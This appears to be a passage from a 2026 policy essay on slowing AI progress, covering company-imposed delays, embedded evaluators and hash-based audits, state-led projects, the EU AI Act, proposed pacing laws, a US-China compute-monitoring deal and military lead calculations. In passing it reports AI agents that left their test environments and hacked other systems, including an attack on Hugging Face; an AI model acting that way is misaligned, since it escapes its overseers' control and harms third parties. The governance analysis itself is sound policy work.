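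How long the delay postpones new capabilities may also be the wrong measure of what Anthropic gained. If thieves could steal the new model's weights (the learned values that make up the network), six weeks of security work before training could prevent a disaster, even if it hardly changed when the first superhuman AI researcher arrives. Whether it does depends on what the security teams accomplish, which outsiders can't see.

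Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about sales, since a model that arrives six weeks late can lose customers to a rival. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up only a few days of research progress. In that case, other companies could copy the delay without falling far behind in ability, though the industry would gain very little time.

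In September, Amodei hoped that a slowdown might provide "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities. The estimated delays fall far short of that, even for a 60-day wait. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The delays so far are evidence that companies will voluntarily delay by weeks, but there is no evidence from them that any company would delay by years.

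### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company have them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. They could also check whether a promised delay is happening. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

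Anthropic has given this kind of access to six METR staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, the company said it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

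Mowshowitz thinks the companies have done something good but have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because it would expose trade secrets. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of the company's pace partly for the same reason. That study was separate from the embedded programme, whose redactions may be narrower.

Redactions don't necessarily stop evaluators from reaching conclusions a company dislikes. In May, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Readers can then see that experts disagree with the company, even if they can't check the experts' reasons.

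METR has less power over AI companies than supervisors have over banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or halt a training run, and Anthropic decides whether METR gets access at all. Independence is also difficult in such a small field. METR disclosed that one co-author of its Anthropic report received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR's updated rules would now require that person to withdraw from the work. METR also acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

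Companies could make some commitments easier to check without revealing secrets. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (LessWrong, 2026), annawang proposes that a company send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. Until a fixed number of days had passed, the company could use that version only for safety testing.

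The auditor would learn when the wait began without seeing the model. But it would still need to know that staff weren't using another version whose hash the company had never sent. Embedded evaluators could look for such versions, so the two methods would work better together than alone.

### Could a company outgrow its state?

If AI could do most research and office work, the company that controlled the best system might become richer and better informed than the government meant to regulate it. Revenue growth is a crude guide to how soon this could happen. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in one quarter. If that rate continued, its revenue would multiply by 4.7 each year, and would rise from $68 billion a year to more than the US federal government collects, a little over $5 trillion a year, in just under three years.

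That projection is very unlikely to come true. Anthropic's growth rate had just fallen by two-thirds, and $5 trillion is about a sixth of the American economy. Customers could pay that much only if AI had already transformed their businesses, and that transformation is slow. Most of the money would also go to the suppliers of chips and electricity.

The more serious argument is about a company's abilities rather than its revenue. It assumes that one company pulls far ahead of its rivals, that its AI can turn this lead into power with little outside help, and that the government fails to act in time. An intelligence explosion makes the first assumption more plausible. Leading American companies are usually only months apart, but if AI progress ran at ten times its old pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The second assumption is more plausible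 for hacking or persuasion than for anything that requires factories.

Governments still control most of what a company needs to operate. A data centre can't move, and it needs land, permits and a lot of electricity. Governments can also restrict chip sales, and they have police and armies, which AI companies lack. The software loop could improve AI without new chips, but it would still need power for existing chips. A government could stop the loop by cutting off that power, regardless of the company's revenue.

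This reply is strongest for large states such as the United States. A small country that depended on one company's data centres for jobs and tax revenue would find it much harder to threaten the company, and a country that only used the company's AI would have no control over the data centres.

Even a powerful government would have to know something was wrong and be willing to act. It might know only about a company's released models while the company ran a much stronger one internally. It might hesitate to switch off the data centres because it relied on the company for cyber defence or feared that a foreign rival would take the lead. A government that controls land and electricity can stop a company, but to steer one it needs people who understand what the company is building.

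A company is therefore more likely to become indispensable to its government than to replace it. That could still give the company's executives enormous influence over public decisions, even if no one inside it attempted a coup.

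## Governments

A government that could shut down an AI company still has to decide what it wants from the company. It can take four roles, and most governments combine them.

| Role | What the state does | Effect on speed | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Applies only the laws that cover every business | Competition sets the pace | Executives and investors |
| Customer | Buys models and services | Faster, if it buys enough to pay for more chips | Executives, though the state can pay for work it wants |
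| Regulator | Sets conditions for training, using or selling a model | Slower wherever the law requires a test or a wait | Executives, within limits that officials set |
| Owner | Runs the leading project or makes its main decisions | Faster if it pools companies' chips, slower if it orders a pause | Officials |

In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Since $200 million is about 0.3 per cent of what Anthropic now earns in a year, the government has little influence as a customer. It could do more by regulating, which can make every company slow down at once, or by taking ownership of the domestic companies, which can end competition between them.

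### The case for a state-led project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The best-known argument for such a project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Project* (2024), a chapter in a series of essays by a former OpenAI researcher. It has five premises:

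1. Superintelligence would be above all a military technology. It could make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. No private company can protect it from a determined foreign state. That would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, secure buildings and physical protection for data centres, with help from the intelligence agencies.
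3. No chief executive should command such a weapon. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while AI companies' own arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.
4. Regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion. Somebody might have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while a rival catches up.
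5. Only a state can beat authoritarian rivals to superintelligence and then stop other countries and terrorist groups from building their own.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He meant this mainly as a prediction, and he thought the government might not run the project well.

The security premise is the strongest. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report on how to protect such a project, concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier company. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a company racing its rivals has a reason to spend less on security than is good for the country.

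Generals can refuse illegal orders because armies need people to carry them out. AI could replace many of those people and so weaken this check on leaders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push the US government to act. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face came close to that. The White House responded to a run of such incidents with a voluntary agreement rather than a takeover. His deadline has not passed, and he points out that American officials dismissed Covid until a few weeks before the country shut down, but an alarming incident evidently doesn't lead straight to a state project.

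### Why several projects might be safer

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects. It finds the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

If there are several AI projects, each has rivals with the expertise to notice misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, so the rest of society has access to AI nearly as good as the developers' own. The law could require a single project to sell access and submit to oversight, but officials could later drop those rules, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers. A single project would also be closer to the government, because it would have only one president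 to answer to.

Merging American companies would end the race between them, but it might not slow the race with China. If three companies with equal numbers of chips merged, their largest possible training run would use three times as much compute, equal to about nine months of growth at the recent rate of four- to fivefold a year. The United States could use that extra lead to proceed more cautiously. But bureaucracy could use up some of the lead, China might merge its own companies in response, and politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

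The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the intelligence agencies, but is also a much more attractive target. Forethought says it isn't expert in security, but sees no reason in principle why a government couldn't help several companies defend themselves.

Aschenbrenner might reply that the merger will happen anyway, but Forethought is unconvinced. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can split the market and both profit. Competition law also works against a monopoly.

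Forethought's case is weakest in how it compares different dangers. Its paper puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher and that only a single project could slow down in time could accept most of the paper's reasoning and still prefer to merge the projects.

### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence make racing self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If both assumptions hold, a rival government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The project would be safe from such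 an attack only if it stayed secret, if rivals didn't understand its importance, or if they thought they could win the race themselves.

A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and control would be hardest to keep during such a leap. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the makers did keep control, whoever ran the system would have more power at home than democratic checks could contain.

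They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it knew the other would too. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A made-up example shows the difference, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for one government.

| The government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
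| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, confident of controlling the result | 4 | 1 |
| Race, fearing war or loss of control | 2 | 1 |

A confident government always does better by racing, because its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. A fearful government does better by racing only if its rival races. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one half. Inspections that raised p from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore lead it to hold back instead of racing.

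Much therefore depends on how dangerous governments believe winning would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but only under particular conditions, and acknowledges that whether those conditions hold today is a separate question. President Trump has played down the wider dangers of AI and warned that strict rules could let China catch up, which puts his government closer to the confident row of the table.

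### Control without ownership

A state can direct a company without owning it. Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to end up like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which are private but build what the military orders. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber for the government in the Second World War, and later used its experience with military jets to build the 707 airliner.

Control could grow in steps:

| Step | What the state gains |
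|---|---|
| Request | A company may agree to stop or restrict some research |
| Disclosure | Officials learn what a company is building and how fast |
| Permission | Officials can block training, internal use or release |
| Contract | The state pays for particular work and sets security rules for the staff |
| Joint venture | Companies pool chips and researchers under state direction |

A government might take over AI development without ever announcing it or putting it to a legislative vote, because each step could look like a modest response to the latest incident. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice-president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the officials who run any AI equivalent.

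Forethought proposes ways to limit a leading company without putting the state in charge of it. For instance, a law could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Davidson estimated, this would keep the leader at most about a year ahead of those rivals. If an intelligence explosion raised the growth to a hundredfold a year, the maximum lead would shrink to six months under the same law, whereas a rule that set the limit in months would have to be rewritten.

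### Could a state act in time?

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law on the subject, and its history shows how long such a law can take. The European Commission, which drafts and enforces EU law, proposed it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After the release, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier companies build.

| Stage | Date | Months after the proposal |
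|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Most duties for high-risk uses begin, originally due in August 2026 | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for AI built into regulated products begin, originally due in August 2027 | August 2028 | 87 |

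The last two dates come from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed it only eight months earlier, so Europe can change an AI law fairly quickly, although this change was mostly a delay.

Most takeoff forecasts are shorter than the time the AI Act took to become law. Davidson's forecast of three years is slightly shorter, and the one year his simple model gives from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence is less than a third as long. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast four months between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher, which is half the time the Omnibus took.

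Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks when Covid spread in 2020. But the Manhattan Project started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a first grant of $6,000. The full effort began only in December 1941. Once leaders agree on the danger, governments can provide money and issue orders quickly, but they take longer to reach that agreement, find competent staff and write workable definitions.

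In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them when evidence warrants it. Officials would need regular figures on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how companies divide their compute. Current reporting laws either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify which figures to report.

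### What governments did in 2026

The American government mostly relied on cooperation. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times), the one-page text calls for four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

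Other parts of the American government used existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC could punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it has no obvious power to stop a company that moves too fast and is honest about it.

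The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their joint statement of 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. This is the clearest case so far of a security agency trying to direct frontier research without a new law or contract.

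European officials have the strongest formal powers over the models themselves. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Losing the European market would hurt Anthropic far more than a 3 per cent fine, which is about 11 days of its revenue. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would also be hard to apply to the internal research where an intelligence explosion would start.

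A Chinese draft of 16 October would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover installing restricted models abroad, but not letting foreigners use them over the internet or exporting technology that is already public. Controls like these could keep valuable methods inside China without slowing Chinese companies' research.

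None of these measures limits how quickly a company may use a new model to build the next one. Proposals for pacing by law are meant to set such a limit.

### A speed limit in law

Amodei outlined American legislation in November 2026 with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) sets out:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
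2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Every company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

InfoCom reports that the fifth element would let the government block training or use when a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. An agency could also extend the waiting period, which Amodei compares to a control rod that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

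If a law required every new model to wait before helping to build its successor, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, even if training took no time. But research would continue during each wait, so Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by only 126 days. Lawmakers would also need to define "new model" carefully, because companies can keep improving an existing model after its main training run.

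David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would end up serving the companies they govern. He had already attacked an earlier proposal for an oversight body as a "DMV for AI", after the office where Americans queue for driving licences (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Sacks expects models to queue for approval while China overtakes the United States. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so a slow approval process could soon create a backlog.

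The accusation of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's outline better than others. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but the price of chips already keeps out all but a few competitors. The waiting period would most hurt the company with the best new model, currently Anthropic. The tighter export controls Amodei also wants would clearly help American companies against Chinese ones, whatever their effect on safety.

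According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. Any agency with the power to block training could favour a friendly company or give in to pressure from a president. Dividing that power among an agency, the courts and independent testers would reduce the risk, but it would also slow decisions that may need to be made quickly.

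Mowshowitz supports the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies enough. He sees no obvious way to specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept another as its real policy. If inspectors know about every model, the waiting period is easier to enforce, because a date is harder to fudge than a judgement about risk.

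Some members of Congress want a ban instead. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover AI systems already in use. Any ban on a technology that doesn't exist yet faces this problem, because a list of traits long enough to catch every dangerous system is likely to cover ordinary products too.

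In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban's effect would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If it covered any AI that helps build its successor, it would prohibit the way Anthropic already works. If it covered only AI that builds a successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one person approve each step. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it applies no matter how many people take part.

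The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the Democrats' sweeping gains in the November elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. Lawmakers are also trying to add three export-control bills that Amodei supports to a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his outline outside Anthropic. Congress also disagrees about state laws. A bipartisan draft from June would have overridden some of them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), while Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

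### A deal between rivals

The usual objection to pacing is that American law can't slow Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project tries to answer it in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in the post that launched it, call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

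Under the plan, governments would forbid rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including their methods, but data centres that serve customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, so that nobody builds an overwhelming lead. Each side could destroy the compute that the other had added since the deal, for instance through remote kill switches, so neither would gain much by breaking the deal.

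Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check what it did, with no world regulator. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, who summarised the plan, report that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors could compare a centre's chips and power use with its declaration and count the chips leaving factories.

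*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN brief, argues that compute is sensible to inspect because frontier AI depends on it. Other promises would be harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack expects severe political resistance to detailed inspection of AI in mobile devices such as weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with similar aims, acknowledges that such an agreement would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets.

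The 1 per cent of compute outside declared data centres might become dangerous as algorithms improve. The plan's defenders argue that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. This is plausible at first, but the open projects would be holding back for a decade, and the secret one could read their published research. At the present rate of progress in algorithms, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 250 in three years. The deal would slow this progress, but over ten years even much slower gains could make a small hidden data centre dangerous, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

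Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a state has broken a promise, but can't give it a reason to keep the promise as its leaders and relative power change. The two sides would also have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. The AI Futures Project admits in its assessment that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. The kill switches are meant to give states a reason to keep their promises, since a state that left the deal would lose its newest computers. That works only if each government believes that the other would really use them, and that the other couldn't use them first to gain an advantage.

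Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale". The two governments made a small start in September 2026, when they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would require each side only to report its incidents, whereas Plan A would require each to open its most valuable data centres to its main rival by 2029.

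## Militaries and the question of a decisive lead

Governments are reluctant to slow their AI companies partly because they fear that a rival would use the delay to build a lead nobody could reverse. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources for complete world domination. This requires much more than being ahead, or even being able to destroy an enemy. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may also require safety from any attack rivals could mount now or later.

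The fear that an intelligence explosion would give somebody this advantage rests on five premises:

1. One company or country is ahead when the explosion starts.
2. Its lead widens.
3. It keeps its methods secret.
4. It turns better AI into military power.
5. Its rivals can't stop it in time.

The argument depends on all five. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, there would be only a 17 per cent chance that all five held.

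The first premise is the most likely to be true. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and Davidson and colleagues think a software-driven explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are.

### Would the lead widen?

Suppose two companies have the same chips and methods, but one starts its software loop six months before the other. In the growth equation for that loop, the second company reaches every level of efficiency six months after the first. How much that delay matters depends on how much progress a company can make in six months.

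Take the accelerating case, with λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes one month. The number of doublings after t months is

D = −10 × log₂(1 − 0.067t)

This gives 7.4 doublings after six months and about 23.5 after twelve. The leader is therefore 7.4 doublings ahead when the rival starts and about 16 ahead six months later, when the leader has made 23.5 doublings and the rival 7.4. At a steady one doubling a month, the lead would stay at 6 doublings, and if the loop fizzled out, it would shrink.

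| Software loop | λ | Gap when the rival starts | Gap six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 0.6 | 7.4 doublings (170 times) | 16 doublings (nearly 70,000 times) |
| Steady | 0.5 | 6 doublings (64 times) | 6 doublings (64 times) |
| Fizzles | 0.4 | 5.2 doublings (36 times) | 3.8 doublings (14 times) |

These are gaps in efficiency, which are hard to translate into ability. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold gain in effective compute with one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Davidson's earlier work put that jump at a hundredfold. By these estimates, sixteen doublings would equal between 1.6 and 2.4 such jumps. A rival that far behind would be at a serious disadvantage, but it isn't obvious that the leader could dominate the world.

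Limits on software would eventually close the gap. If software can become at most 10^13 times as efficient, the leader in this example runs out of improvements after about 14 months, when the rival is 32 doublings behind. The rival reaches the limit six months later. Davidson and colleagues also describe a "bumpy" scenario, in which the explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. The gap would then peak at about 8.5 doublings in the eighth month and close by the fourteenth. In either case, the leader has only months to use its software advantage, unless it also pulls ahead in chips during that time.

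A rival with more chips could also overtake the leader. The growth rate in this model rises with compute, so a rival with twice the leader's chips would be only 10 doublings behind at the end of the year, and one with four times as many would be ahead. China is unlikely to have that many chips soon, but several American companies might if they merged.

Ord also expects the feedback loop to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But the generation times he discusses would limit this effect. If training a better model always takes at least three months, a six-month head start amounts to at most two generations.

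### Could the leader keep its methods secret?

The calculation assumes that nothing leaks, but Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American ones, partly by training on the outputs of American models. Leading Chinese firms also release many of their models for anyone to download, so a third country can have a system some months behind the best without developing one.

Theft could close the gap faster. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. China could run the model immediately if it had the weights, but with only the recipe it would need the chips and months for its own training run.

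Stolen methods would go out of date faster in an explosion, so leaks would be less useful. In the accelerating example, a three-month-old copy would be about three doublings behind in the third month and ten behind in the twelfth. The leader could also stop releasing models. Leaks are therefore a good reason to expect a lead to stay small in a slow takeoff, but a weaker reason in a fast one.

### From better AI to military power

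Inventing a technology first has often brought little military benefit. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. In 1918, Britain's navy had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but the American and Japanese navies went further in reorganising their fleets around carriers.

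Military power depends on economic power, and Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country's economy gains most from a general-purpose technology when it spreads throughout that economy, which takes many ordinary engineers and several decades. Around 1900 Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machines more widely.

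Both books describe technologies that people had to learn to use, whereas advanced AI might do much of the learning itself. It could write the software that connects it to an army's systems, and perhaps plan the army's reorganisation. But it couldn't make generals trust its advice or build a fleet of drones in a week. Cyberattacks are the main exception to these limits, since they need no new equipment and few people.

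The American military has adopted AI software quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic described itself in June 2024 as the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. An earlier note by the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

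The raid on a foreign capital came only 19 months after the first deployment. But Claude was presumably helping forces that could have carried out the operation without it, so we can learn little from its use about whether AI could let a weaker army beat a stronger one.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company's lead becomes a military lead only if the company and the armed forces agree on terms. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, failed to agree. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

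Amodei objected to surveillance on principle. American law lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, though he thought such weapons might prove essential one day.

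The department insisted on "any lawful use" of Claude. It threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was indispensable.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and the department then made it under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court and got opposite results:

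| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, on federal supply chains |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two judges to one |
| Main reason | The department broke procedural law and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights | Anthropic could alter how Claude behaves |

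The appeals judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

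The ruling lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

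The department could replace Claude fairly easily. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. The dispute hardly slowed Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, while its defence contract was worth at most $200 million.

A single company can therefore do little to stop a military use that its competitors will support. But a government can lose access to its country's best AI if it quarrels with the company that makes it. The appeals court's reasoning would apply to almost any supplier, since every developer trains its models and most can update them. A military that takes this worry seriously has a reason to want its own models, which adds to the pressure for a state-led project.

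On 12 June the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, and the company responded by switching off both for every customer. The restrictions lasted until 30 June and reportedly led other countries to renew their efforts to depend less on American technology.

### Nuclear weapons

A country with much better AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't come to dominate the world. This is weak evidence that a lead in AI wouldn't be decisive, because the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them against the Soviet Union.

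*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance could prevail in conflicts short of nuclear war, while one with a strategic monopoly would also have nothing to fear from its rivals' nuclear weapons.

A strategic monopoly would be very hard to achieve. Suppose a rival has 400 nuclear missiles. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of them and missile defences had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining 20, there would still be a 64 per cent chance that at least one got through. If both figures were 99 per cent, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent. Better AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers or intercept missiles, but the attacker could never test the whole plan. It would also need to build the sensors and interceptors, which takes factories and time.

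Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than they protect its influence. Few governments would start a nuclear war because a rival had hacked their banks or taken over their export markets. A country that leads in AI might therefore gain enormous power over a nuclear-armed rival without making its missiles useless. That power would fall short of Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, but governments might fear it enough to act.

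### Deterrence by sabotage

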